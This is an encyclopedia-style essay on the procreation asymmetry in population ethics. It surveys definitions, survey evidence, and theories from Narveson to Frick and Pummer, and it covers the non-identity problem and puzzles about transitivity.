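# The Procreation Asymmetry: No Duty to Create Happy People, a Duty Not to Create Miserable Ones

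## What the asymmetry says and what a theory of it must decide

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that deals with choices about how many people will exist and who they will be. Imagine two couples, each deciding whether to have a child. The first couple know that their child would live in constant misery that nobody could relieve, and the second know that their child would be happy. Neither couple's decision would affect anyone else's welfare. Many philosophers find it obvious that the first couple ought not to have the child and that the second may choose either way. Together, these two judgments make up the procreation asymmetry. They are puzzling because the child's own welfare seems to settle the matter for the first couple but to have no bearing on it for the second.

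Discussions of the view usually put numbers on lifetime welfare. Welfare is above zero in a good life, one worth living, and below zero in a bad life, one that is worse for the person living it than no life at all. Zero is a low threshold, and a merely hard or disappointing life may be well above it. Philosophers disagree about where ordinary lives fall. The economist Dean Spears (2019), in *The Asymmetry of Population Ethics*, notes that some think a financially secure person in a rich country today has a life only barely worth living, and that some think even privileged lives are not worth living.

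The main rival to the asymmetry is the total view, on which we ought to bring about the greatest sum of welfare, whoever has it. A child with welfare of 1 adds as much to that sum as a child with welfare of −1 takes away, so one couple's duty to have their child is as strong as the other couple's duty not to have theirs. Jeff McMahan (1981), in *Problems of Population Theory*, pointed out that on this view it would normally be wrong to remain childless, and it could be better to expand a population even if everyone in the larger one were worse off than everyone in the original.

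### The definition and its variants

In *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (*Mind*, 1967), the philosopher Jan Narveson tried to defend utilitarians against the charge that they must want as many happy children as possible. He argued, roughly, that a duty must arise on someone's account, and concluded that a child's own prospects can ground a duty not to have it but never a duty to have it. This was an early person-affecting view, on which what matters is how acts affect particular people for better or worse.

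The famous slogan came six years later, in Narveson's "Moral Problems of Population" (*The Monist*, 1973, p. 80): "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Later writers sometimes credit it to the 1967 article, which does not contain it. The mistake is understandable, since Narveson later summed up that article in nearly the same words. Broome (2005) called the thought behind the slogan the intuition of neutrality. Neutrality gives only half of the asymmetry, because someone neutral about all new lives has no objection to creating miserable ones.

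McMahan named the asymmetry and gave its standard definition on page 100 of a review essay in *Ethics*. On this definition, the fact that a person's life would be worse than no life at all is a strong moral reason not to create them, while the fact that their life would be worth living is "no (or only a relatively weak) moral reason" to create them. McMahan thought that common sense supported this view but that it was very hard to defend.

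The words in brackets separate two versions. On the strong version, the fact that a life would be happy is no reason to create the person who would live it. On the weak version, it is a reason, but a weaker one than the reason against creating someone whose life would be equally bad. Most later statements of the asymmetry use the strong version. Jake Earl (2017), in *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry*, writes of "no moral reason", and Johann Frick (2014), in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, denies that there is any reason to create a life just because it would be worth living.

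The weak version is easier to believe, but it may not support the verdict people want, which is that the happy couple are free not to have the child. The couple have no reason against having the child, so if an unopposed reason settles what one ought to do, even a very weak reason obliges them to have it. Anyone who holds the weak version and also thinks the couple are free to decline must explain how a reason can be unopposed and still not create a requirement.

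Derek Parfit (1984) gave the best-known illustrations of the two halves in *Reasons and Persons*, in a section of chapter 18 headed "An Alleged Asymmetry". The Wretched Child would have a life worse than nothing. The Happy Child would have a life well worth living, but the parents would be slightly worse off for having it. A believer in the total view could therefore try to say that the parents' interests excuse them for not having the child. John Broome answered this with a similar couple, who stay childless because their own lives will go better that way. Few people would think they act wrongly. Broome's explanation is that we think the couple had no positive reason to have the child in the first place, not that their own good outweighed such a reason.

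Nils Holtug's often-cited version from 2001 is, like McMahan's, about reasons. It holds that no level of well-being that a person could have gives us a moral reason to bring her into existence. Other versions are about what we ought to do. In *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, Thomas (2019) considers a choice between creating nobody and creating some additional people, with no effect on anyone who exists independently. We ought not to create them if their lives are certain to be bad, and we may create them but need not if their lives are certain to be good. Still other versions are about which outcomes are better. *Adding Happy People*, by Pummer, presents and rejects the claim that adding miserable people is bad but adding happy people is not good.

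Someone can accept one of these claims without the other. They may think that one more happy person would make the world better and still deny that anyone has to create that person. Thomas treats it as a serious possibility that total welfare measures how good outcomes are without always generating requirements. This matters for reading the surveys, because evidence against the asymmetry as a claim about better and worse is not necessarily evidence against it as a claim about what couples must do.

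### Do people hold it?

Several defences of the asymmetry start from its intuitive appeal rather than derive it from something else, so it matters whether people actually find it intuitive. Spears tested this in late 2014 on Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Respondents read about a couple with two children and a happy family who saw reasons for and against conceiving another. They then said whether each of seven possible facts counted morally in favour of having the child, counted against it, or was irrelevant. One fact was that the child would have an especially good and happy life, and another was that its life would be full of pain and not worth living. The other five, such as that the child would be especially good at sports, were included to help respondents get used to an odd kind of question.

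Of 232 respondents, 74.1% treated both the good life and the bad life as morally relevant, 12.5% gave the asymmetric answer that the bad life matters and the good life does not, and 8.6% said that neither matters. Results were similar in a separate group of 186 who answered on a nine-point scale, where 74.7% treated both as relevant and 15.1% gave the asymmetric answer.

The order of the questions also affected the answers. In the larger group, about 80% of respondents who saw the bad life first counted both facts, compared with 68% of those who saw the good life first. The effect appeared mainly among people who did badly on a short test of trick arithmetic questions. Spears reads this as a sign that some people are initially drawn to the asymmetry but reject it on reflection.

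Jonas Aaron (2022), in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'*, argues that the questionnaire cannot support the headline figure. Respondents may have thought that a happy child would bring joy to its parents and siblings. They may have taken the good news about the child to remove a worry, such as illness, which is different from giving a reason in favour. Or they might have thought that the child's happiness weakens the reasons against having it without itself being a reason in favour. Respondents with any of these thoughts could only answer "in favour".

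Aaron also points to a follow-up in which each respondent considered just one level of quality of life, on a scale from 0 (the worst possible) to 10 (the best possible). Even at 10, only about 47% counted it in favour of having the child. Spears had repeated that design with 264 people, telling half of them that everyone except the baby would be equally well off either way, and found no difference between the two groups. This partly answers the point about parents and siblings, but not the other two.

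Spears (2022) answers in *Reply to Aaron* that no questionnaire is perfect, and that an intuition that takes so much philosophical care to isolate hardly counts as one that comes before theory. This is a fair point about how widely people share the intuition. But a respondent who ticked "in favour" because the news settled a worry has not rejected the strong asymmetry, and nobody knows how many of the 74% ticked it for that reason.

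Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, took the couple out of the story. They asked 157 Americans to imagine a world of one million people, all with neutral lives, and to rate how much better or worse it would become if one more person joined it. On a seven-point scale with 4 as the midpoint, an extremely happy addition scored 5.06 and an extremely unhappy one 3.08. These are nearly equal distances from the midpoint, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. A further study of 369 people varied the starting population:

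| Starting world | Adding a happy person | Adding an unhappy person |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 5.64 | 2.38 |
| 10 billion neutral people | 4.74 | 3.14 |

Respondents were not neutral about adding happy people, and in these two studies they did not even give misery more weight than happiness. They did give it more weight when Caviola and colleagues asked about whole populations. On average, 474 respondents said that about 75% of people would have to be happy for a world to be better than no world. When the instructions specified that the happiness and the misery were equally intense, the average fell to about 61%, and the most common answer was 51%. Another study, with 789 people, found a stronger preference for fewer unhappy people than for more happy people. William MacAskill has cited the judgments about adding one person as evidence of symmetry, and *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good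 to Make Happy People?"* objects that this describes the answers to only one question in the survey. The objection is right about the wider pattern, but a tendency to give misery more weight supports at most the weak asymmetry.

None of these studies asked whether anyone ought to create a happy person. Caviola and colleagues note that people may think one state of the world is better than another without thinking they are required to bring it about. The surveys provide real evidence against the claim that adding happy people is not good, rather less against the claim that their happiness is no reason to create them, and hardly any against the claim that a couple who could have a happy child may stay childless.

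### Three cases that divide the versions

Accepting both halves of the asymmetry settles little, because few real decisions are like those of the two couples, who each consider one possible child and whose choice makes no one else worse off. Thomas presents a series of harder cases, three of which show the main choices involved in building a theory of the asymmetry. The numbers represent lifetime welfare.

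| Case | Option A | Option B | Totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-identity | Eve at 1 | A different person at 10 | 1 and 10 |
| Costly addition | Adam alone at 10 | Adam, Eve and Cain at 9 each | 10 and 27 |
| Mixed addition | Nobody | Three people at 10, 10 and −1 | 0 and 19 |

The total view requires option B every time. Supporters of the asymmetry disagree among themselves about all three.

The **non-identity problem** is that a choice can lead to worse lives without being worse for anyone, because it changes who is born. If your parents had conceived at a different time, they would have had a different child. Parfit describes a girl who has a child very young and gives him a poor start in life. If she had waited, she would have had a different child with better prospects, and this boy would never have existed. Unless his life is worse than nothing, her decision was not worse for him. McMahan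 explains that large social policies have the same effect because they alter the timing of countless conceptions. After several generations, there may be nobody alive who would have existed under the alternative policy, so a policy that badly lowers the quality of life in the distant future may be worse for nobody.

A *wide* version of the asymmetry requires creating the person at 10 over Eve at 1, while a *narrow* version permits either. Most people want the wide verdict for the girl, but it is hard to reconcile with the strong asymmetry. If a good life is no reason to create anyone, it is unclear why a better life should be a reason to create one person over another. Thomas also reports a counterexample to the wide version from David Boonin. Suppose Eve is a horse, with the modest welfare of a good equine life, and the alternative is a human being at 10. Breeding the horse does not seem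 wrong. Thomas leaves the matter open.

**Costly addition.** Adam exists whatever happens, but he loses one unit of welfare if Eve and Cain are created. A *hard* version of the asymmetry forbids creating them, because it forbids adding happy people at any cost to the average welfare of those who exist anyway. A *soft* version permits some cost. The soft version Thomas uses as a model permits it as long as total welfare doesn't fall. It would therefore allow Adam to drop from 10 to 9 here, but would forbid an outcome with all three at 3, because the total would fall from 10 to 9.

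Melinda Roberts supports the hard version with an example in which you can either feed a starving child or create an extra happy one, and you ought to feed the starving child. The soft version must permit replacing a world of very good lives with a vastly more populous one in which the same people and many others all have lives barely worth living, which many find intolerable. Thomas suspects that Roberts's example may be persuasive partly because the agent has power over someone in need, which is a separate moral matter. Thomas does not choose between the hard and soft versions.

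**Mixed addition.** We can create three people or nobody. Eve and Cain would each have a life at 10, and Abel would have a life at −1. If bad lives count against an act and good lives don't count at all, only Abel's life counts, so we must create nobody. The same reasoning rules out any future population that would include even one bad life, which in practice means any future population. Thomas finds this unacceptable and is drawn to offsetting, the idea that good lives can cancel the objection to an act without ever making the act required. On that view, we may create all three people or nobody.

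Offsetting makes the hard version more difficult to defend. In both costly addition and mixed addition, one person has an objection worth one unit of welfare, and two people get good lives. If those two lives can justify creating Abel, it is puzzling that they cannot justify making Adam's life slightly worse. A defender of the hard version can reply that Adam exists either way and has a claim not to be made worse off for the sake of people who need never have existed. But Abel also has a claim not to be given a bad life, and it is hard to see why his claim should be easier to cancel than Adam's.

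## Finding one reason that supports both halves

Frick divides the puzzle into two challenges. We have reason to benefit existing people, for example by saving their lives, so why do we have no reason to benefit someone by giving them a life? And if we have reason not to create someone because their life would be bad for them, why do we have no reason to create someone because their life would be good for them? To answer without just restating the asymmetry, its defenders need a single idea that implies both halves and is believable on other grounds.

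### Duties with an "if" in them

In the 1967 article, Narveson reads utilitarianism as the view that everyone should be as happy as possible. This means that if a person exists, that person should be as happy as possible, not that there should be extra people. Narveson answers the objection that a happy child raises the general happiness with a story about a country called Fervia, whose king announces that the happiness of the Fervians is about to increase greatly. He means that a city of extremely happy Martians is joining the country. The average will go up, but no particular Fervian will be happier, because the king has only changed who counts as a Fervian. A couple who have a happy child likewise change who is in the population. The child has not become happier, because there is no earlier or alternative state of the child to compare.

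But the story could also be told with wretched Martians. Their arrival would make no Fervian less happy, so by the same reasoning there seems to be nothing wrong with having a miserable child. Narveson needs a further argument to rule this out, and he finds one in the logic of duties.

The duty to relieve suffering is conditional, in that if anyone is suffering, we should relieve it. We fulfil this duty if we relieve the suffering or if nobody is suffering, and we break it only if there is an actual person whose suffering we could have relieved or prevented and did not. A duty to make people happy would work in the same way. A childless couple have not broken it, because they have no child whose happiness they have neglected. But a couple who have a child who is bound to be miserable break the duty to relieve suffering, because the child suffers and they could have prevented it. Narveson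 compares these duties to the duty to keep promises, which does not oblige us to make as many promises as possible. The comparison fits the miserable child too, since we should not make a promise that we know we cannot keep.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion depends on which duties we assume. Narveson notes that if we had a duty to make everyone as happy as possible, we would break it by having any child we knew would fall short of that, and he doubts that utilitarians have such a duty. A believer in the total view will reject the "if" and say that our duty is to bring about happiness, which the childless couple have failed to do. Narveson replies that a duty must arise on someone's account. His argument depends on this premise, which needs its own defence.

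### Complaints and losses

McMahan argued in 1981 that Narveson could not state the premise consistently. Narveson held that being conceived cannot benefit or harm anyone, but he also wanted to count a miserable child's suffering as a harm to that child. If creating people never harms them, there is no such harm. Narveson could instead count the suffering impersonally, as more misery in the world, but he would then be abandoning the person-affecting view. Saying that every duty is a duty to someone does not help either, because if a couple fulfill their duty by not having the miserable child, there is never anyone they owed that duty to.

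McMahan suggested a repair on Narveson's behalf. It accepts that creating someone can harm or benefit them after all, but holds that an act is wrong only if someone who exists or will exist has a complaint against it. A miserable child has a complaint, but a happy child whom nobody conceives does not, because that child never exists. Both halves of the asymmetry follow from this one idea, which also has some appeal outside procreation, since we often explain why an act is wrong by pointing to the person it wrongs.

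The repaired account fails on the non-identity problem. McMahan describes a woman with a temporary condition because of which any child she conceived now would be handicapped. If she waits, she will have a different child without the handicap. If she does not wait, and her child's life is worth living, nobody has a complaint. For such cases, Narveson added a rule that people who have decided to have a child should have the happier one. McMahan replied that the less happy child is worse off than *somebody else* would have been, which gives that child no complaint. The rule is also incomplete, because it does not determine which group is happier when planners must choose between a large group with more total happiness and a small group with more happiness per person.

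Jonathan Bennett tried to get the same results from a rule about which people count. According to the rule, whether we are obliged to do something depends only on the welfare of those who would exist if we did *not* do it. If we do not have the happy child, it will not exist, so its happiness cannot oblige us to have it. If we do not refrain from having the miserable child, it will exist, so its misery can oblige us to refrain. In *On maximizing happiness*, Bennett (1978) explained that creating a miserable person is wrong because of the real misery of an actual person, not the threat of misery to a possible one.

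Bennett's main argument for the rule was that it is harmless. McMahan denied this, because the rule gives the same answer as the complaint account when the woman refuses to wait. Bennett also accused opponents of making a philosophical mistake by deploring cases where "some happiness lacks a person". McMahan pointed out that when we approve of a couple's decision not to have a miserable child, we seem to be welcoming a case where some misery lacks a person. If Bennett is right, that must be a mistake too.

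Parfit thought the best explanation of the asymmetry was the principle that, other things equal, it is wrong to do what would be bad for, or worse for, the people who ever live. This principle is much like the complaint account, but Parfit rejected it. One can loosen it so that an act is worse for people whenever another act would have been better for people, whoever they are. On this looser principle, the woman should wait. But Parfit concluded that it just restates the total view, and McMahan agreed, provided that creating a person benefits them by the whole balance of good over bad in their life. The couple who could have a happy child would then be obliged to have it.

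The phrase "the people who ever live" also causes a problem because who those people are depends on what we do. Frick asks us to suppose that we must create either J, who would live in agony for 25 years, or K, who would live in agony for 50. If only people who actually live count, then once we have created J, it was wrong to create J and would have been right to create K. If we create K instead, the reverse is true. A defender of complaints can avoid this by comparing the complaints that would exist if we created J with those that would exist if we created K. J's complaint would be smaller than K's, so we should create J.

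Campbell and Kaczmarek (2025), in *The parent trap*, object to theories on which an act's rightness depends on whether the agent performs it. They argue that on all such theories in the literature, merely having some wrong options available can oblige people to create happy children, even if doing so leaves the parents worse off.

According to Melinda Roberts's variabilism, everyone matters morally, including people who will never exist, but not every loss does. Someone suffers a loss when an act leaves them with less welfare than they could have had. The loss counts morally only if they exist in the outcome where they suffer it. A miserable child's loss therefore counts in full, while the loss of a good life by a child who is never born has no moral weight because the child does not exist in that outcome.

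Variabilism gives the narrow and hard verdicts on the cases in the previous section. Eve, at 1, has lost nothing, because she could not have had a better life, so we may create her instead of a different person at 10. When Eve and Cain join Adam, his loss of one unit counts, but the losses they would suffer by never existing do not, so we must not create them. In *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry*, Earl repeats Frick's charge that variabilism is ad hoc, since Roberts's only ground for treating the losses differently is that doing so gives the asymmetry. The charge has less force against someone who already thinks that complaints are what make acts wrong, because only people who exist can have complaints. But that person must then accept the narrow verdict about Eve.

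Earl proposes splitting the act of creation into stages. We have no reason to *begin* creating a happy person, but we have a strong reason not to *finish* creating a miserable one, because by the later stage there is an actual individual to protect. Earl's hardest case is a dying scientist who can switch on a machine that will conceive and gestate a child who is certain to be miserable, with nobody left to intervene. When the scientist acts, only a sperm and an egg exist, so the revised principle gives no reason against switching on the machine. Earl suggests criticising the scientist on other grounds, such as adding needless suffering to the universe. This is a large concession, because the future child's misery is surely the main thing wrong with the act.

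### Reasons conditional on existence

Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, argues that our reasons to give people good lives are conditional on their existence, much as our reasons to keep promises are conditional on our making them. Frick thinks earlier critics of the total view changed the wrong part of it. They disputed *whose* welfare gives us reasons, for example by counting only those who already exist or only those who ever will, but they still treated welfare as something to promote. This left them no way to favour the happier of two possible children.

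On Frick's view, we have reason to make a conditional true, namely that if we create someone, their life is worth living. When a child's life would be good, we can satisfy this reason whether or not we have the child, so it favours neither choice. When a child's life is bound to be bad, we can satisfy it only by not having the child. This is close to Narveson's argument, with reasons in place of duties. Frick's main addition is an answer to the non-identity problem. There is a standard for each possible person, which is that their life should go well. If we are going to create one of two people, we have reason to pick the one whose standard we can meet more fully. So we should create the person at 10 rather than Eve at 1, although we could also have created nobody.

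Critics have challenged both steps. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, judge the account more plausible than earlier ones but note that the conditional principle yields both halves only when combined with two inference rules. Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, doubts the rule for choosing between standards. One person's standard and another's are of the same kind only if we already care about how well people in general fare, and nobody in particular has a complaint against our creating Eve.

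A more basic objection is that Frick assumes the asymmetry without arguing for it. Frick holds that a person's suffering in an outcome can be a reason against that outcome even if the person does not exist yet. *Against Conditional Beneficence*, an online critique, replies that a person's flourishing in an outcome could equally be a reason for it. It also says Frick conflates two claims: that we should care about welfare for people's sake, and that we have reason to do so only if they exist. One could accept the first and still want to create someone who would enjoy life, for that person's sake. Aaron (2022) also denies that the conditional view follows from the idea that we should benefit people for their own sake, and argues that the proposed analogies to the asymmetry all fail.

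Gregory Kavka had already compared creating people to making promises in the volume that McMahan reviewed in 1981. Kavka argued that someone who can keep only one promise, and has already made one, should not make another. Likewise, we should not add people if this would prevent us from doing our best for those who exist. But Kavka also thought that creating happy people was valuable, and McMahan objected that we see no similar value in making extra promises. This difference is also the main weakness of Frick's comparison. The comparison shows that a reason can have the conditional structure that the asymmetry needs, but not that our reasons to care about welfare have it. Someone who thinks that a happy life is good for the person living it may see little resemblance between such a life and a kept promise.

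### Reasons that permit without requiring

A defender of the asymmetry must also explain why it is all right to have an ordinary child. Every life contains some pain and disappointment, so if only the bad parts counted, it would be wrong to create almost anyone. The difficulty about mixed addition therefore arises within a single life too. McMahan (2009), in *Asymmetries in the Morality of Causing People to Exist*, concluded that the asymmetry depends on a distinction between two ways the good things in a possible person's life might count. They might give us a reason to create the person, or they might cancel, or offset, the reasons against doing so. For the asymmetry to be true, they must have cancelling weight but no reason-giving weight.

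McMahan found the distinction strikingly ad hoc. Benefits to existing people both give us reasons to act and cancel harms, and it is unclear why the benefits of being created should cancel harms without also giving us a reason to create someone. McMahan also suspected that benefits might cancel harms less than they seem to. Most people think it wrong to harm someone without their consent as a means of giving them an equally large benefit. If benefits do not fully cancel harms there, they may not do so in procreation either, and it may be wrong to create some people whose lives would be only just worth living.

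Pummer's 2024 paper gives offsetting a more familiar basis. Suppose you can save a stranger from a boulder only by putting your legs in its path. The stranger's life is a *requiring* reason to help, one that makes it wrong not to help unless something counts against it. The loss of your legs is a *permitting* reason. It makes it permissible to refuse without making it wrong to help. Pummer applies the same distinction to creating people:

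- The suffering in a possible life is a requiring reason not to create the person.
- The happiness in it is not a requiring reason to create them.
- The happiness is a permitting reason to create them.

Suppose Amy would have 60 years of happiness and six months of suffering. Her happiness makes it permissible to create her despite the suffering, but we may also decline. Pummer derives this from complaints and gratitude. If we create Amy, she could complain about the six months and be grateful for the 60 years, but if we do not create her, she has no complaint. The rescue case supports only part of the argument. It is an example of a reason that permits without requiring, but the permission there protects the interests of the person acting. Amy's happiness is someone else's interest, and other people's interests usually create requirements for us. Pummer needs the point about complaints to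 explain why Amy's happiness does not require us to create her.

Pummer also allows happiness in one life to offset suffering in another, though it counts for less than happiness in the sufferer's own life. On this view, it may be wrong to create Albert, with 60 years of happiness, if we must also create Zara, with six months of nothing but suffering. But it is permissible to create billions of very happy people along with one who is marginally miserable. Pummer does not settle how much people who exist anyway may lose for the sake of creating new people, and so does not choose between the hard and soft versions.

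Pummer's answer to the non-identity problem depends on why one life is worse than another. In each row below, we can create Amy, Bobby or nobody.

| Amy | Bobby | May we create Amy? |
|---|---|---|
| 60 years happy, 6 months suffering | 60 years happy, no suffering | No |
| 40 years happy, no suffering | 60 years happy, no suffering | Yes |
| 40 years happy, 6 months suffering | 60 years happy, 6 months suffering | No |

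In the top row, Amy's suffering counts against creating her, and her happiness does not make creating her permissible, because Bobby would be just as happy. In the middle row, nobody would have a complaint. Pummer accepts that many people will still think it wrong to create Amy, but suspects they are not really imagining a life without a single dull or painful moment.

The bottom row needs another idea, which Pummer calls silencing. In one example, pressing a button saves Fred from a broken toe and, as a side effect, creates Amy, who will have 60 years of happiness and six months of suffering. Pummer thinks that you must press it. But six months of suffering is worse than a broken toe, so Amy's happiness must have silenced the reason her suffering gives against creating her. Similarly, Bobby's 20 extra years partly silence the reason against creating him, so the reason against creating Amy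 is stronger than the reason against creating Bobby.

This gives the verdict most people want, but in a strange way. It is wrong to create Amy if each life contains one bad day, but permissible if neither contains any suffering. Choosing Amy seems objectionable because of the 20 missing years, yet on Pummer's view those years matter only because they affect how much a bad day counts.

### Settling for a weaker asymmetry

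Sceptics think this machinery is a sign that something has gone wrong. In the 2009 paper, McMahan gives a short argument for symmetry. Creating a miserable person is bad for them, even if it is not worse for them than never existing. We have reason not to do what is bad for people in this way, so we have reason not to create miserable people. Creating a happy person is good for them in the same way, so by parallel steps we have an equally strong reason to create happy people. McMahan could find no good explanation of why the argument should work for misery but fail for happiness, yet thought the conclusion unacceptable because it could oblige us to create a happy person when we could instead save existing people from losing almost as much.

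The common view that harming people is worse than failing to benefit them offers a compromise, but it supports only the weak asymmetry because it still leaves some reason to benefit people. McMahan noted that if enough happy people were at stake, the reason to create them would outweigh the reason to save someone's life. In 2009 McMahan found this very hard to believe, and ended by suggesting that the strong asymmetry might be the only view that fits our strongest intuitions, though the prospects of defending it were poor.

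Pummer was less hesitant in the 2016 essay *Adding Happy People*. Pummer thought it would be wrong not to press a button that would create billions of happy people on lush, uninhabited planets without making anyone worse off. One argument was that the boundaries between persons may not matter morally, in which case it makes no difference whether happiness goes to an existing person or a new one. Pummer gave more weight to a simpler argument: adding suffering is bad wherever it occurs, so adding happiness is good wherever it occurs. Pummer dismissed every attempt to defend the asymmetry as a failure.

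In the 2024 paper, Pummer takes the opposite side and does not discuss the earlier essay in the main text. The two works disagree more about duty than about value. Pummer takes no position in the later paper on whether more happy people would make the world better, but denies that such an improvement could put us under any moral pressure to create them. Someone who rejects that separation of value from duty has a reason to prefer the earlier view.

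McMahan moved in the other direction. McMahan (2024), in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, accepts that we have some reason to create happy people and ranks it last of four. For harms and benefits of equal size, the order from strongest to weakest is:

1. the reason not to harm someone who exists anyway;
2. the reason not to create someone who would suffer the harm;
3. the reason to benefit someone who exists anyway;
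4. the reason to create someone who would enjoy the benefit.

The reasons not to harm an existing person and not to create a miserable one differ little or not at all in strength, while the reason to benefit an existing person is substantially stronger than the reason to create a happy one. This ranking answers Frick's objection that a general difference between harming and benefiting cannot explain why creating a happy person seems so much less pressing than helping an existing one. McMahan explains that the reason to benefit someone is stronger if they would otherwise be worse off. But an existing victim of harm would also be worse off than they might have been, and McMahan does not say why that should make so little difference, so part of the original puzzle remains even in the weaker view.

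McMahan acknowledges that the weak view conflicts with what most people believe, since they deny that we have any reason to create someone just because they would be happy. Earl adds that if we had such a reason, a conscientious person would have to weigh the happiness of each child they might have had, which hardly anyone does or seems at fault for not doing. The weak view implies that the woman with the temporary condition should wait, because the later child's life would contain more good. But most people think the reason to have a happier child instead of a less happy one is stronger than the reason to have a happy child instead of none. McMahan cannot see how it could be stronger, since having no child produces less good than having the less happy one.

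McMahan's third worry is the Sadistic Conclusion, named by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. If harms weigh more than benefits, it may be wrong to create someone whose life is only slightly worth living. Creating a hundred such people would be worse, and creating enough of them would be worse than creating one person whose life is not worth living. McMahan thinks the view that harms weigh more can perhaps escape this result. He still regards that view as the most plausible one available, because our ordinary beliefs about procreation probably cannot all be true.

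## Choosing among three or more options without contradiction

Both halves of the asymmetry concern a choice between creating someone and not creating them. Real choices usually include a third option, such as creating the child but giving them a better start, and views that seem sound for two options can lead to contradictions when there are three.

### Why good lives cannot all be exactly neutral

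In *Should We Value Population?*, Broome (2005) concludes that at most one level of welfare can be neutral, in the sense that adding a person at that level leaves the world exactly as good as it was. Suppose someone could exist at level 1 or at level 3, with no effect on anyone else. If creating happy people is neutral in this sense, the world with her at either level is exactly as good as the world without her. "Exactly as good as" is transitive, so the two worlds that contain her must also be exactly as good as each other. But the world with her at level 3 is better, because she is better off in it and nobody is worse off.

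A defender of neutrality can retreat to incomparability. Sartre described a student who had to choose between looking after his mother and leaving to fight for France. Plausibly, neither choice was better than the other, yet they were not equally good either. If adding a happy person is neutral in this looser way, the contradiction disappears, because "neither better nor worse than" is not transitive. Broome replies that this kind of neutrality is "greedy". The following numbers fit Broome's example:

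| World | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | does not exist |
| B | 5 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

C is better than B, since the same people have more welfare in total and share it more equally. B is not worse than A, since the woman's life is neutral. So C is not worse than A. If it were, A would be better than C and C better than B, which would make A better than B. But C differs from A in only two ways: the man is worse off, perhaps because he dies at sixty instead of eighty, and there is an extra person whose existence should make no difference. A loss plus something neutral ought to be a loss, but here the neutral addition has cancelled the loss.

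Broome estimates that global warming will kill tens of millions of people, but it will also change how many people are ever born. If that change is neutral in the greedy way, it could cancel the badness of those deaths. Broome finds this absurd and gives up neutrality as a claim about goodness, but allows that a couple who could improve the world by having a child may have no responsibility to do so.

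Economists have given the looser neutrality a precise form. A critical-level theory subtracts a fixed level from each person's welfare before adding up the results. Broome (1996), in *The Welfare Economics of Population*, objects that no single level fits our intuitions. A low level implies that existing people should make sacrifices to create anyone whose life would be above it, while a high level implies that they should make sacrifices to prevent modestly good lives. Using a critical *range* of levels avoids this. One world is then better than another only if its total is higher at every level in the range. If the range runs from zero to infinity, adding any good life is neutral.

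Broome tested this theory on a world of two people at level 1, to which we could add one person at 3 and another at −1. With a critical level of *c*, the world is worth 2 − 2*c* without the newcomers and 4 − 4*c* with them. The larger world is better when *c* is below 1 and worse when *c* is above 1, so the theory does not rank the two, and the good life offsets the bad one. Broome considered this a problem, though perhaps one for the intuition of neutrality itself, whereas a supporter of offsetting will welcome it.

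Thomas points out a different problem. A critical range with no upper limit gives a transitive ranking and implies the asymmetry, but it never requires us to create anyone, however much existing people would gain. Suppose that creating Eve at 50 would raise Adam from 10 to 1,000. At any critical level above 1,040, it is still better to leave Adam at 10 and Eve uncreated, so the view does not rank creating her as better. Most supporters of the asymmetry would think that Adam's gain is enough to make creating her better.

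### A cycle in what we ought to choose

Thomas accepts that "better than" is transitive and works with a different relation, which is that we ought to choose one option over another when only those two are available. This relation can run in a circle:

| Option | Adam | Eve | Cain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | does not exist | does not exist |
| 2 | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| 3 | 95 | 125 | 125 |

We ought to choose option 2 over option 1, because Adam gains and the others get good lives. We ought to choose 3 over 2, because the same people exist and their total welfare is 345 instead of 315. But a hard version of the asymmetry requires choosing 1 over 3, because good new lives cannot justify Adam's loss of five units. So whichever option we pick, we ought to have picked another. A soft version permits either choice between 1 and 3. This removes the cycle, but transitivity still fails, since we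 ought to choose 3 over 2 and 2 over 1, yet need not choose 3 over 1.

One response is to assess all the options together. Harm minimization, which Michael McDermott proposed in 1982, defines the harm to a person in an option as the largest amount by which they could have been better off, with non-existence counted as zero. We add up the harms to everyone who exists in each option and choose the option with the smallest total. For two options, this captures the asymmetry in the same way as the complaint account. Thomas tests it on a case from Jacob Ross:

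| Option | Adam | Eve | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | does not exist | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 3 | −200 | 100 | 220 |

Harm minimization requires option 1, but option 2 is the Condorcet winner, the option we ought to choose over each of the others when we compare them two at a time. Even harm minimization favours option 2 in both comparisons. It goes wrong when all three options are available because it treats Eve's 80-unit shortfall from the 100 she could have had as a reason against option 2. But only option 3 would give her more than 20, and it is terrible for Adam. Choosing option 1, in which Eve never exists, is a strange way to answer her complaint. Thomas concludes that any acceptable theory must satisfy the Condorcet criterion, which requires us to choose the Condorcet winner if there is one.

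### Two problems for complaint theories

Newer complaint theories handle Ross's case, but *The Procreation Asymmetry, Improvable-Life Avoidance, and Impairable-Life Acceptance* (Thornley 2023) uses two examples to show that they fail in other cases.

Under Joe Horton's theory, an act is wrong if someone can reasonably object to it. An objection is reasonable only if some alternative is better for the objector, has more total welfare, and is not itself open to reasonable objection. Suppose we can create Amy at welfare level 1, Amy and Bobby at 49 each, or Bobby alone at 100. Bobby can object to the second option because he could have had 100, which exceeds the combined 98. Amy cannot object to being created at 1, because the only option better for her is the one Bobby can object to. So we may create Amy at 1 but not both people at 49. Thornley calls this kind of result improvable-life avoidance.

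Abelard Podgorski's theory compares options in pairs and lets the good lives in an option offset complaints against it. One option defeats another if it has less complaint left after this offsetting. An option is forbidden only if some rival defeats both it and everything it defeats. Suppose we can create either Amy at welfare 100, or Amy at 0 and Bobby at 2. We must choose the first, since Amy's complaint of 100 against the second far exceeds the 2 that Bobby's life offsets. But if we could also create Bobby alone at 1, creating Amy at 0 and Bobby at 2 would become permissible, because it defeats this new option and creating Amy at 100 does not. The theory therefore implies impairable-life acceptance, on which the mere possibility of making Bobby's life slightly worse permits us to make Amy's life enormously worse.

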